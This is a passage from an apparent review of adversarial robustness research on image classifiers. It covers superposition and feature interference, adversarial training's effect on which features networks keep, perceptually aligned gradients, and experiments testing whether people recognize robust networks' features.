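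Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, tested the hypothesis of Benz and colleagues that early stopping improves the transfer of adversarial examples because networks move from robust to non-robust features during training. They trained one ResNet-50 on the robust dataset of Ilyas and colleagues and another on their non-robust dataset, then measured transfer to ten standard networks throughout training. Under the hypothesis, transfer from the first network should fall with training while transfer from the second should rise. Instead, both peaked around the same times and then declined.

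They also reversed the test by applying perturbations from a network trained on ordinary images to four others, one trained on the robust dataset and three on non-robust or relabeled ones. The same stage of the first network's training produced the perturbations that transferred best to all four.

Gubri and colleagues found that the best time to stop training was just after a scheduled cut in the learning rate, the size of each weight update. Moving the cut earlier or later generally moved the peak with it, and without a cut there was no peak. Each cut also reduced sharpness, or how steeply the loss rises when the weights change slightly. They then trained networks with sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the highest loss in a small neighborhood of the current weights. On CIFAR-10, the mean success rate on ten other networks was 56.6% after ordinary training, 67.7% with the best early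 stop, and 77.3% after full training with sharpness-aware minimization.

The experiments are weakened by impure datasets, since the non-robust dataset also contains robust features and the robust one is not pure either. The reversed test is stronger because two of its four targets had learned from relabeled adversarial examples, in which non-robust features are almost the only ones that lead to correct answers on ordinary images. Together, the two tests are good evidence that a shift from robust to non-robust features does not explain the benefit of early stopping. They do not directly measure which features a network learns first or cover the benefit of removing normalization.

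Crawford and colleagues suggest a third explanation. They found that sharpness-aware minimization specifically protects a network against attacks on its own quirks. An attack on a source network with fewer quirks has fewer chances to exploit something other networks lack, so more of each perturbation would act on features the networks share, some of which could be non-robust.

### Adversarial training of the normalization layers alone

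A standard network might still contain the features needed for robustness but give them too little weight. Walter, Stutz and Schiele (2022) tested this in *On Fragile Features and Batch Normalization in Adversarial Training*, using a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. They froze all of a standard network except its batch normalization layers, which hold 0.15% of its parameters, and then trained those layers adversarially. As a control, they did the same with a network whose frozen weights were random. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack at 8/255 on 1,000 test images.

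| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.9% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial training of all weights | 82.3% | 41.6% |
| Standard, then adversarial training of normalization layers only | 70.3% | 29.5% |
| Random weights, adversarial training of normalization layers only | 56.7% | 2.0% |

Adjusting a tiny fraction of the standard network's parameters gave it about 70% of the robust accuracy of full adversarial training, but its clean accuracy fell by more than 25 points. The control had almost no robustness, so the adjustment must have used something standard training had put into the frozen weights.

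Walter and colleagues found that the adjusted layers multiplied their inputs by smaller factors on average, which they suggest switched off some of the network's fragile features. This fits the view that normalization layers partly control which features a network relies on. But the adjustment affected every layer, so it could also have changed what the later units computed. Switching features off may also not be enough to make a classifier both accurate and robust. *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?* kept only the robust components of its standard models and did not get such a classifier. Walter and colleagues likewise attribute the remaining gap to robust features that a network can learn only through full adversarial training.

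## Superposition and the features that adversarial training drops

Walter and colleagues' experiment suggests that adversarial training works partly by switching off fragile features. Which features it drops may depend on how a network stores them. A layer can store more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Some researchers now argue that this overlap is a major cause of adversarial examples.

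### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a layer has two outputs and stores three features, with the directions

$$v_1 = (1, 0), \quad v_2 = (0, 1), \quad v_3 = (0.71, 0.71).$$

The layer's output $h$ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength $a_i$ of its feature. To read feature $j$ back, the next layer takes the inner product of $h$ with $v_j$, which gives

$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

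The sum on the right is called interference. Features 1 and 2 are at right angles, so they do not interfere with each other. Feature 3 overlaps with both, so raising feature 1 by 1 raises the readout of feature 3 by 0.71, although feature 3 itself has not changed.

Suppose each feature is evidence for one class, and the network chooses the class with the highest readout. An input with 0.6 of feature 1 and nothing else has readouts of 0.6, 0 and 0.42, so the network correctly chooses class 1. If an adversary adds 0.3 of feature 2, the readouts become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.64, and the network chooses class 3, even though the input contains no evidence for it.

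An ordinary input with the same two strengths would cause the same mistake. Superposition therefore works well only if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs and few occur together. An adversary can combine features in ways that ordinary inputs rarely do.

Some overlap is unavoidable in common networks. For example, a ResNet-18 computes 1,000 ImageNet class scores from a layer with 512 outputs, and 1,000 directions cannot all be at right angles in 512 dimensions (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*).

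### The toy model

Most of the research uses a small network that Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Toy Models of Superposition*. Its input $x$ is a list of $n$ feature strengths. Each is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

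Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, $b$ is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training minimizes the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. For inputs with a single active feature of strength 1, the loss, added up over the features, is

$$\sum_i I_i\left(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\right)^2 + \sum_{i \ne j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2.$$

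The first sum falls when the network stores more features, and the second rises when their directions overlap. Because of the ReLU, two features can point in opposite directions without interfering unless both are active. A negative offset can also cancel a small positive overlap. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored two features when all five were always present. At 80% sparsity it stored four, in two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without the ReLU, storing more features than there are dimensions never helps.

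An adversary can overwhelm this filtering by making small changes to many overlapping features at once. Suppose 20 dimensions hold 100 features whose directions all have length 1. Leaving the ReLU aside, a perturbation of $\ell_2$ length $\epsilon$ can then raise a typical readout by at least $\sqrt{100/20}\,\epsilon$, or about $2.2\epsilon$. Without overlap, the same perturbation could raise a readout by at most $\epsilon$.

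### Overlap and vulnerability

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used a toy model with 100 features and 20 dimensions. They trained 30 copies at sparsities from 0 to 90% and attacked each with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, chosen to increase its reconstruction error. The more features a network stored per dimension, the more vulnerable it was. The correlation between the two was about 0.99 under a second attack, which targets one output at a time. The main exception was that vulnerability dropped when features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

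Changing the sparsity also changes the test data, which somewhat confounds the comparison. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparse inputs should make a network look more robust, because fewer of its outputs are active and open to attack, so the true effect is larger than the measured one.

They then trained new copies on an equal mixture of clean and perturbed inputs. At a given sparsity, these robust copies stored fewer features per dimension than the standard ones. Where they compared the overlaps in detail, the average overlap between two different features was about twice as large in the standard toy network as in the robust one. Many robust copies were also harder to attack than expected from their amount of superposition, so vulnerability probably depends on how the feature directions are arranged as well as how many there are.

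The factor of two applies only to toy networks, in which the true features are known. For real image classifiers, Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, a second kind of network that reconstructs a layer's activations from a few active units in a much larger set. They trained them on ImageNet ResNet-18 networks with $\ell_2$ training radii of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active units, the reconstruction error was smaller for the more robust networks, which they interpret as less superposition.

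The smaller error has at least one other possible explanation, though they could think of none. A robust network ignores much of the fine detail in an image, so each image may activate fewer features. The autoencoder's error would then be smaller even if the features overlapped as much as before.

Gorton and Lewis also counted active autoencoder units. In the last stage of the network, clean images activated 126 units on average, images perturbed with the one-step method 128, and images perturbed with PGD 351. Interference could explain the increase under PGD, since one perturbation would disturb many features. But an autoencoder trained on ordinary images might also need many units to reconstruct any unusual activation. Gorton and Lewis could not test whether superposition causes vulnerability in real networks, because they had no way to change the amount of superposition in one.

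### Predicting the perturbation from the directions

Stevinson and colleagues used the feature directions to work out which perturbation should be the most damaging. In their toy task, each input contains evidence for several classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence. A network compresses the input $x$ to $h = W_e x$ and scores class $c$ as $w_c \cdot h$. The researchers recomputed the correct label after each attack and counted the attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct label.

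A perturbation $\delta$ changes $h$ by $W_e\delta$, and so changes the gap between the scores of classes $k$ and $j$ by $(w_k - w_j)\cdot W_e\delta$. For a fixed $\ell_2$ length, the change is largest when

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j).$$

Each input therefore changes in proportion to how well its direction lines up with the difference between the two classes. With the three directions used earlier, an attack from class 1 to class 2 has $w_2 - w_1 = (-1, 1)$, which is perpendicular to $v_3$. The best perturbation is then proportional to $(-1, 1, 0)$ and does not change the evidence for class 3. If the third direction is $(0.71, -0.71)$ instead, the best perturbation is proportional to $(-1, 1, -1.41)$. This changes the evidence for class 3 the most, even though class 3 is neither the original class nor the target.

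The example also shows why an attack may transfer poorly. The perturbation $(-1, 1, -1.41)$ moves the gap by 4 in the network it was made for, but only 2 in the network with the original directions. Both networks have three features in two dimensions, so the amount of compression alone doesn't determine which attacks work.

The perturbations that PGD found pointed in nearly the same directions as the predicted ones. Their cosine similarity was 0.97 with 6 classes in 2 dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, where 1 is a perfect match and random directions scored about 0. More compression made the networks easier to attack. With five dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 87.2% at two classes per dimension to 33.5% at four.

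When there were as many dimensions as classes, Stevinson and colleagues found no successful attack in 1,000 attempts. This follows almost directly from the setup, because a network with a separate dimension for each class can compute the label formula exactly, so an attack can change its answer only by changing the correct label. The experiment shows that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples, but they say it may not be necessary.

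They also varied which features tended to occur together. Features that are often active together get directions that interfere less, so strong correlations leave fewer possible arrangements. With uncorrelated features, separately trained networks arranged their directions differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred between them. When features were active in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the features in a ring, the networks' arrangements were nearly identical up to rotation, and 98% transferred. Rotating all the directions together doesn't change their overlaps, so the best perturbation stays the same.

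### Image classifiers with a narrow layer

To test the account on images, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the class scores of a vision transformer, a common type of image classifier. They then compared the directions of the ten CIFAR-10 classes with the effects of PGD perturbations:

| Dimensions | Average overlap | Match with prediction | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, $\ell_\infty$ radius 2/255 |
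|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The match is the correlation between the predicted and actual effects on classes other than the original and the target. In a narrow layer, the overlaps predict quite well which other classes' scores a perturbation will raise or lower. For example, an attack that changed the prediction from "truck" to "car" also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse".

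The last column is a problem for the broader theory. Average overlap fell by four-fifths, yet robust accuracy rose by only 2.3 points. Of the images that the network classified correctly before the attack, it still classified about 20% correctly afterward with a two-dimensional layer and 15% with a ten-dimensional one. Stevinson and colleagues cite the nearly constant robust accuracy as evidence that small capacity isn't what makes networks vulnerable, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images fell with narrower layers. But the same figures suggest that overlap between class directions has little effect on how vulnerable an image classifier is. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, because the experiment didn't control it.

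Networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 arranged the classes similarly, with "cat" near "dog". But when training started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy was close to 100% and the order of the classes varied randomly between runs.

### Which features adversarial training drops

Elimadi concluded that adversarial training reduces superposition in the toy model because the network stops storing non-robust features. To test this, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features by 6.0 and called them robust, and multiplied the other 70 by 0.2 and called them non-robust. At all four sparsities tested, between 78% and 90%, the adversarially trained network kept the 30 robust features and dropped the other 70. The standard network kept all 100 at the two highest sparsities.

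The experiment's setup nearly guaranteed the exact match. The attack radius was a tenth of the average input length, or roughly 0.9 to 1.4 for these data. No non-robust feature can exceed 0.2, and all the active ones in a typical input have a combined length of only 0.5 to 0.7, so an attack can erase them all at once. Each active robust feature has a strength of at least 4.7, far more than the attack can remove. Storing a feature is useful only if its value after the attack still tracks its true value, which here is true of the robust features but not the non-robust ones. Features with strengths just above and just below the radius would have made a harder test.

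The toy network also has no labels to predict, so the definition of a useful feature doesn't apply. "Non-robust" here means "weak". Elimadi acknowledges that the setup only approximates the original idea.

An earlier experiment in the same paper is more informative. All 100 features had the same distribution, so none was more robust than another in the data, and the attack was too small to erase even one active feature. Adversarial training still made the network drop more features than standard training did. Storing fewer features to reduce interference could explain this. Elimadi instead attributes it to a difference between robust and non-robust features, which these data did not contain. Elimadi did find more interference among the dropped features than the kept ones, but only after rescaling every direction to the same length. Before rescaling, the dropped features' directions had lengths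 below 0.01, so their measured interference may mean little.

Li and Li prove a mechanism by which adversarial training can favor strong features over weak ones. Their simulation used images of 16 patches. One patch contained a robust feature with strength 2, and the other 15 contained a non-robust feature with strength 1. Early in training, the weight on a feature grows in proportion to the sum of its cubed strengths across patches, which is $2^3 = 8$ for the robust feature and $15 \times 1^3 = 15$ for the non-robust one. The growth also depends on the current weight, but this starts out about the same size for both. In standard training, the non-robust weight therefore grows faster. The loss then becomes small, and training nearly stops before the network has learned much of the robust feature.

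Adversarial training begins the same way. But once the non-robust weight is large enough, the attack cancels the non-robust feature and its weight stops growing. An attack with a radius of 1.2 can completely remove a feature of strength 1 but only reduces one of strength 2 to 0.8. The robust weight therefore keeps growing and eventually dominates. In the simulation, this switch came after about 150 passes through the data, and robust accuracy was zero until then.

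This proof is more general than Elimadi's experiment, but it assumes that the attack is at least about as strong as the non-robust features. It covers single-step gradient attacks on a two-layer network. Its prediction for standard training differs from the results of Benz and colleagues, whose networks with batch normalization relied on robust features first.

### Removing part of a feature

In Allen-Zhu and Li's model, adversarial training removes only the dense mixture from each neuron, a change they call feature purification. The main version of the model has as many dimensions as dictionary components, so a shortage of dimensions cannot cause the mixture.

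It comes from gradient descent. The label in their model is the sign of a weighted sum of all the components' strengths. The direction that combines all the components with those weights therefore correlates with the label, and each training step adds a little of it to every neuron. A neuron that specializes in component $j$ ends up, apart from its overall scale, as roughly

$$M_j + c\,\frac{k}{d}\sum_{i \ne j} w^\star_i M_i.$$

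Here $M_i$ is the direction of component $i$, $w^\star_i$ is its weight in the label, $d$ is the number of components, $k$ is roughly the number present in one image, and $c$ is a constant. The sum hardly affects the output for ordinary images, so standard training does almost nothing to remove it. Even neurons that start without the mixture acquire it.

The result resembles interference, because a neuron for one component also responds slightly to all the others, and an adversary can add up these responses. Such responses in a trained network therefore do not prove that it ran out of dimensions. The mixture also points in much the same direction in every network trained on the task, so Allen-Zhu and Li can prove that perturbations transfer in their model.

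In one experiment, they fixed the early layers of a ResNet-34 at adversarially trained weights and gave the remaining layers standard training. Robust accuracy was still 0%, so standard training of the later layers alone was enough to make the network fragile. Their finding that adversarial training barely changes most neurons is less certain. They stopped the adversarial training once accuracy matched that of an earlier adversarially trained network, because with longer training the neurons can change much more and even swap roles.

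### Whether non-robustness belongs to the data or the network

Ilyas and colleagues treat non-robust features as part of the data. If so, even a network with dimensions to spare should learn them, and another network should be able to learn from the perturbations. Stevinson and colleagues propose that robustness depends on how a network stores a feature. The same feature could be robust in a network that stores it at right angles to the directions that affect the decision, but fragile in one where it overlaps with them. If they are right, extra dimensions should make a network more robust even if the images stay the same, and attacks should transfer only between networks that arrange their features similarly.

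The toy models show that either cause is enough by itself to make a network vulnerable to adversarial examples. In Li and Li's model, standard training produces a fragile network even though all the features are orthogonal to one another. Compression creates adversarial examples in the task of Stevinson and colleagues, where every feature is direct evidence for the label. The two explanations are therefore compatible, and a real network could have both problems.

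The relabeling experiments are hard to explain by overlap alone. Gorton and Lewis suggest that new networks can learn from relabeled images because the perturbations contain mixtures of useful features. That may explain the results with random labels, but the results with permuted labels are harder to explain. In the toy task, a small perturbation leaves the original class with the most evidence, so a network trained on permuted labels should fail on ordinary inputs. The CIFAR-10 networks trained this way did much better than guessing, which suggests that the photographs contain useful non-robust features.

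Overlap between feature directions may better explain the adversarial examples that Nakkiran constructed. These fooled one network but rarely transferred to others, and new networks trained on them learned almost nothing. We would expect these results if each network arranged its feature directions differently, as the toy networks with uncorrelated features did. But Nakkiran did not measure overlap, and other quirks of a single network could produce the same results.

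How much each cause contributes in real image classifiers is unknown. Measuring this would require changing how a network stores features in all its layers while keeping the images and task the same. The narrow-layer experiment did this for the last layer only, and robust accuracy hardly changed.

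## Whether people can recognize robust features

Researchers often describe robust features as meaningful to people, although the definition does not require this. The early evidence came from researchers' own judgments of pictures made with robust networks. In later experiments, other people tried to identify such pictures, with more mixed results.

### Early evidence from pictures

*Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) compared standard and robust ResNet-50 networks by altering starting photographs so that each network's representation of them matched its representation of target images. The altered images still looked like the starting photographs when the standard network was used, but looked like the targets when the robust network was used, even if a target belonged to a class absent from the training data.

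Engstrom and colleagues also visualized single units of the representation layer by adjusting an image to maximize one unit's activation. Units of the standard network mostly produced patterns that looked meaningless, while units of the robust network produced motifs that the researchers could name, such as stripes or red limbs. A given robust unit produced the same motif from different starting images, and the test photographs that activated it most strongly also contained that motif. The researchers did not make the search favor smooth or natural-looking images. Others had done so to get clearer pictures from standard networks, but this makes it hard to tell how much of a picture comes from the network.

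They judged all these pictures by eye, but they measured how far a photograph had to change before its representation came close to the target's. A small change was enough for the standard network, while the robust network required a change much larger than the training radius. The measurement does not show that a person would recognize the result of such a large change.

Researchers call a network's gradients perceptually aligned if changing an image along the gradient of a class score makes it look more like that class. Some also use the term for gradients that highlight the relevant parts of the image. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, asked whether only adversarial training produces such gradients. They tested randomized smoothing, which averages a network's outputs over many noisy copies of an image and makes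 the resulting classifier provably robust to small $\ell_2$ perturbations.

Kaur and colleagues ran targeted PGD on ImageNet photographs with an $\ell_2$ radius of 40, or about 26/255 per value if the change is spread evenly. The smoothed network and an adversarially trained one both produced pictures that resembled the target class, while a standard network produced what looked like noise. With more smoothing, the pictures tended to show one coherent object, and with less, parts of objects were scattered around the image. Some pictures made little sense as a whole, such as a solar dish made of several overlapping dishes. This evidence also consists of example images, and Kaur and colleagues did not test whether other people could name them.

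Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained classifiers directly to have aligned gradients and found that this made them more robust to adversarial attacks. The link between aligned gradients and robustness therefore works in both directions.

### Robustness off the data manifold

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) proposed an explanation for this link in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*. Photographs make up a tiny part of all possible images. In their explanation, this part is a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than an image has pixel values. A small change to a photograph may keep it on the surface, as slightly darkening a dog's fur does, or move it off, as adding static does.

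The first step is a theorem about a network's response to random noise. Let $f$ be one of the network's outputs, $u$ the noise, and $u_{\text{off}}$ the part of the noise that points off the manifold. The network is off-manifold robust if the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u_{\text{off}})-f(x))^2\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x+u)-f(x))^2\right]}$$

is small. For very weak noise, the change in $f$ is the inner product of the gradient and the noise. The average of its square is the squared length of the gradient times the variance of the noise. The same calculation for $u_{\text{off}}$ gives the squared length of only the off-manifold part of the gradient, so $\rho$ is the share of the gradient's squared length that points off the manifold. A gradient that has a length of 3 along the manifold and 1 perpendicular to it, for example, has $\rho = 1/(9+1) = 0.1$. Off-manifold robustness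 and a gradient that lies close to the manifold are therefore the same property, at least for very small changes.

The second step concerns an ideal classifier, which knows exactly how probable every image is in every class. Srinivas and colleagues divide an image into a signal, the pixels that carry information about the label, and a distractor, such as a background that is equally likely for all classes. The gradient of the ideal classifier is

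$$\nabla \log p(y=i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid y=i) - \sum_j p(y=j \mid x)\,\nabla \log p(x \mid y=j).$$

In the distractor pixels, $\nabla \log p(x \mid y)$ has the same value $d$ for every class. Since the class probabilities add up to 1, the right-hand side there is $d - d = 0$, and the ideal gradient highlights only the signal. Srinivas and colleagues hypothesize, but do not prove, that gradients look meaningful to people exactly when they highlight only the signal. They also note that some datasets have no distractor, because the background helps predict the class.

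Robust training would bring a network closer to the ideal by reducing its off-manifold sensitivity. One form of robust training penalizes the squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of an on-manifold part and an off-manifold part. A classifier needs some on-manifold sensitivity to tell a dog from a cat, so reducing that part makes classification worse. It does not need the off-manifold part to classify any training image, so training can reduce that part without making classification of those images worse.

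Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that this last step is not a rigorous proof. The step also works less well for non-robust features that predict the label. In the two-direction example of Ilyas and colleagues, the data hardly varied along the narrow direction, but that direction separated the classes as well as the wide one did. An estimate of the manifold that keeps only the main directions of variation would leave out the narrow direction, but a network that ignored it would lose useful information.

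### Three levels of robustness

Srinivas and colleagues tested the account on CIFAR-10. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses each image to 128 numbers and rebuilds it, and used it to estimate 128 on-manifold directions at each image, out of 3,072. They then changed images by the same distance on and off the manifold and measured how much the outputs of various ResNet18 classifiers changed.

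Measuring whether gradients look meaningful is harder. As a stand-in for human judgment, they used a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. The model estimates the score, the direction in which an image becomes more probable. They compared each classifier's gradient with the score using LPIPS, a similarity measure based on AlexNet activations that agrees well with human judgments of how similar two images look.

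They made the classifiers increasingly robust with adversarial training, randomized smoothing or gradient penalties, and all three methods led through the same stages:

| Regime | Sensitivity off the manifold | Sensitivity on the manifold | Accuracy | Similarity of gradient to score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | High | High | High | Low |
| Bayes-aligned | Low | High | High | Highest |
| Excessive | Low | Low | Falls sharply | Declines again |

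More robustness therefore does not always improve alignment. Once a network becomes insensitive to changes along the manifold, it also stops responding to differences between real objects.

The results fit the theory, but the measurements are indirect. No people took part, and agreement between LPIPS and human judgments of photographs may not carry over to gradients. Comparing changes of equal length also tests a weaker condition than the theorem requires. If the average squared response off the manifold were a tenth of the average on it, about 70% of the gradient's squared length would still lie off the manifold, because there are 23 times as many off-manifold directions.

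### Perturbations that change what people report

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether perturbations from robust networks are meaningful to people. They perturbed photographs from the nine Restricted ImageNet classes using ResNet50 networks with different training radii. Online participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose one of the nine classes.

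The largest perturbations had an $\ell_2$ radius of 30, or about 20/255 per value if spread evenly. When they came from a network with a training radius of 3, about 90% of participants' answers no longer matched the original class. With targeted perturbations from the same network, participants chose the intended class 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing. Perturbations of the same size from a standard network had almost no effect, and blending in part of a photograph of the target class did not work either. The robust network's perturbations were therefore an unusually efficient way to change what people saw.

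The effect depended on the training radius. Perturbations from a network trained with a radius of 1 affected people less than those from a network trained with a radius of 3. At a radius of 10, untargeted perturbations were less effective than at 3 for the same amount of change, although targeted ones still worked well. Even at a radius of 3, perturbations had to be about twice as large to cause the same share of errors in people as in a separately trained robust network.

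This is good evidence that robust networks respond to some of the same patterns as people, especially since the participants did not know which network had made an image. But it does not show that people recognize all of a network's robust features. A perturbation toward "dog" might combine a visible snout with other patterns that raise the network's "dog" score just as much but that people would not recognize. Participants would still answer "dog" because of the snout.

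### Model metamers

A more demanding test is whether people recognize every image that a network treats as equivalent to a photograph. Vision scientists call two physically different stimuli metamers if they look the same to an observer. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made model metamers, which produce almost the same activations in a chosen layer of a network as a natural image does.

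The researchers started from random noise and adjusted it in 24,000 steps to match the photograph's activations. They kept a metamer only if the match was far closer than that between random pairs of training images and the network gave it the same label as the original. Each layer receives only the previous layer's output, so a match in one layer carries through to all later ones. The differences between the photograph and its metamer therefore don't affect those later layers.

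The experiments used 400 photographs from 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and knife. About 20 participants in each experiment saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and picked one of the 16 categories, so guessing would be correct 6.25% of the time. Metamers from the early layers of standard networks were easy to recognize because they closely resembled the originals. Recognition fell for metamers from later layers and was near chance for those from the last layers, many of which looked like noise. Training on much larger datasets did not solve the problem, nor did training on images with altered textures to make networks rely more on shape.

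Adversarial training made metamers from the late layers significantly more recognizable in every network that Feather and colleagues tried, but still less recognizable than natural images. Training on random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. Making the search favor smooth images improved the metamers of a standard AlexNet, but less than adversarial training did, so removing fine grain does not fully explain the benefit.

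However, more robust networks did not reliably have more recognizable metamers. Across 26 networks, robustness and recognition had a correlation of 0.73, but most of this came from the difference between networks with and without adversarial training. In a separate set of 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet were about equally robust, but the one whose design reduced distortion from downsampling had much more recognizable metamers, especially in its middle layers. Feather and colleagues conclude that something about adversarial training other than robustness itself makes metamers more recognizable.

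They also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Other networks generally failed to recognize late-layer metamers from a standard ResNet50 but did better with those from adversarially trained versions. Across 219 layers of different networks, the metamers that other networks recognized were largely the ones that people recognized. This suggests that many metamers are unrecognizable because of quirks in what a particular network ignores, and that adversarial training removes some of these quirks.

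### Recent experiments with people

Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, also studied what networks ignore, but they deliberately searched for differences. They first made a reference image that strongly activated a ResNet50's unit for a class, such as "cup". They then looked for images that kept the unit active but differed from the reference as much as possible in a chosen layer. Maximizing the difference in pixels mainly changed brightness and contrast, while maximizing it in a middle layer changed texture and maximizing it in a deep layer changed pose.

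Twenty-five participants sorted the images into 12 classes. When the search maximized the difference in pixels, images from the robust network were easier to recognize than those from the standard one. When it maximized the difference in a deep layer, images from the robust network became much harder to recognize and those from the standard network became easier, so the robust network lost much of its advantage. Adversarial training limits the effect of small changes in pixels, but it may do little to make a network's deeper layers ignore what people ignore. All the images came from a generator trained on natural-looking pictures, which may have made some of them easier to recognize.

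Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026), in *MAME*, tested the reverse, whether people notice changes in what a robust network measures. They altered photographs along directions derived from texture-like statistics in three layers of a robust ResNet50. Eight participants saw the original and altered images in random order, then said which one a third image matched. A program adjusted the size of the change until participants were right about 71% of the time. Changes based on the first layer had to alter the image much more before people noticed them than changes based on the two deeper layers.

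This result does not contradict that of Tausani and colleagues. People may notice a small change in something that a deep layer measures, while the class unit does not respond to larger changes that matter to people. Kamao and colleagues did not test a standard network, so their experiment cannot show what adversarial training contributed. Noticing a difference between two images is also easier than recognizing what either shows.

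*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* used four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers. The researchers searched an image generator for pictures that two of the classifiers labeled differently, for example as "lion" and "race car". They made 1,008 such images, and 60 participants chose between the two labels, with ten judging each image.

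Each of the four classifiers agreed with participants' choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority choice of the other participants predicted the same answers 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers' scores are less striking than they appear, because exactly one of the two disagreeing classifiers matches whichever label a participant chooses, so the average over all four has to be 50%. Four classifiers that usually agree with people but make different mistakes could produce the same scores, because the search looks for those mistakes.

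The researchers also tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the images, which avoids this problem. On average, these agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Robust classifiers therefore share some of people's judgments on these images but often choose differently. The images were designed to be unusually difficult, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary photographs. The experiment did not include standard classifiers. In earlier work on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the paper describes, people usually agreed with the robust network on images designed to make it and a standard network disagree.

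### Comparison with monkey visual areas

If robust features are closer to the ones people use, robust networks might also resemble the visual areas of a primate brain more closely. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) tested this with recordings from two macaque monkeys. The recordings came from V4 and IT, two areas involved in recognizing objects, and covered 3,200 images in eight categories.

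Two observers can both tell cars from boats and still differ on which cars look most like boats. Decision variable correlation measures such differences. For each pair of categories, Qian and colleagues reduced the activity of a brain, or of a network's representation layer, to 25 dimensions and found the direction that best separated the categories. An image's position along that direction is its decision variable, which shows how strongly the observer's response to the image favors one category. They correlated the two observers' decision variables across the images of each category, corrected for measurement noise, and averaged the results.

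| Comparison | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| 43 standard networks with the monkeys | 0.29 |
| 9 robust networks with the monkeys | 0.27 |
| 13 networks trained on larger datasets with the monkeys | 0.24 |
| Robust networks with one another | 0.69 |

The robust networks resembled one another more than the two monkeys resembled each other, but they were no closer to the monkeys than standard networks were. Separately trained networks can therefore share features that a primate brain does not. The robust networks may agree partly because they were trained in similar ways, and other measures of similarity between them have to be considered separately.

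The recordings covered only 100 neurons per monkey, and Qian and colleagues warn against generalizing to people, for whom the objects may matter in different ways. The method compares which images an observer finds typical of a category, so people might still recognize a network's features even if the network scores low.

### How a robust network can use unfamiliar cues

The experiments with people show that adversarial training makes a network's features more recognizable on average, but they do not support treating "robust" as another word for "meaningful to people". Feather and colleagues explain why with sets of images. A fully robust network has to label as "dog" every image that people cannot distinguish from a photograph of a dog. For the network's features to match human perception, people would also have to see a dog in every image that the network represents like the photograph,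 which robustness does not guarantee.

Neither condition implies the other. A network that passed every image through unchanged would meet the second condition, because its only metamer for a photograph would be the photograph itself, but a classifier built on it would not necessarily be robust. A robust network can fail the second condition if it ignores things that people need to recognize an object. If it identifies dogs by their ears and snouts alone, it may represent a jumble of ears and snouts the same way it represents a dog. Adversarial training does little to prevent this, since it only uses images within a small radius of the training photographs, and the jumble is far outside that radius.

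A network can also respond to a pattern that people do not use, such as a difference in brightness between scattered pixels. Suppose the average of 500 scattered pixel values minus the average of 500 others is always close to 20/255 for dogs and −20/255 for cats. An adversary who can change every value by up to 8/255 can reduce the difference by at most 16/255, so it would still be about 4/255 for a dog. Adversarial training would therefore not teach the network to ignore the feature, even though a person would see at most a faint grain.

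## Transfer of robust features from one network to others

Many networks may use a pattern that means nothing to people. Researchers can test this with transfer. If a perturbation computed on one network, the source, changes a pattern that a second network also uses, the second network should respond too.

### What a transferred perturbation measures

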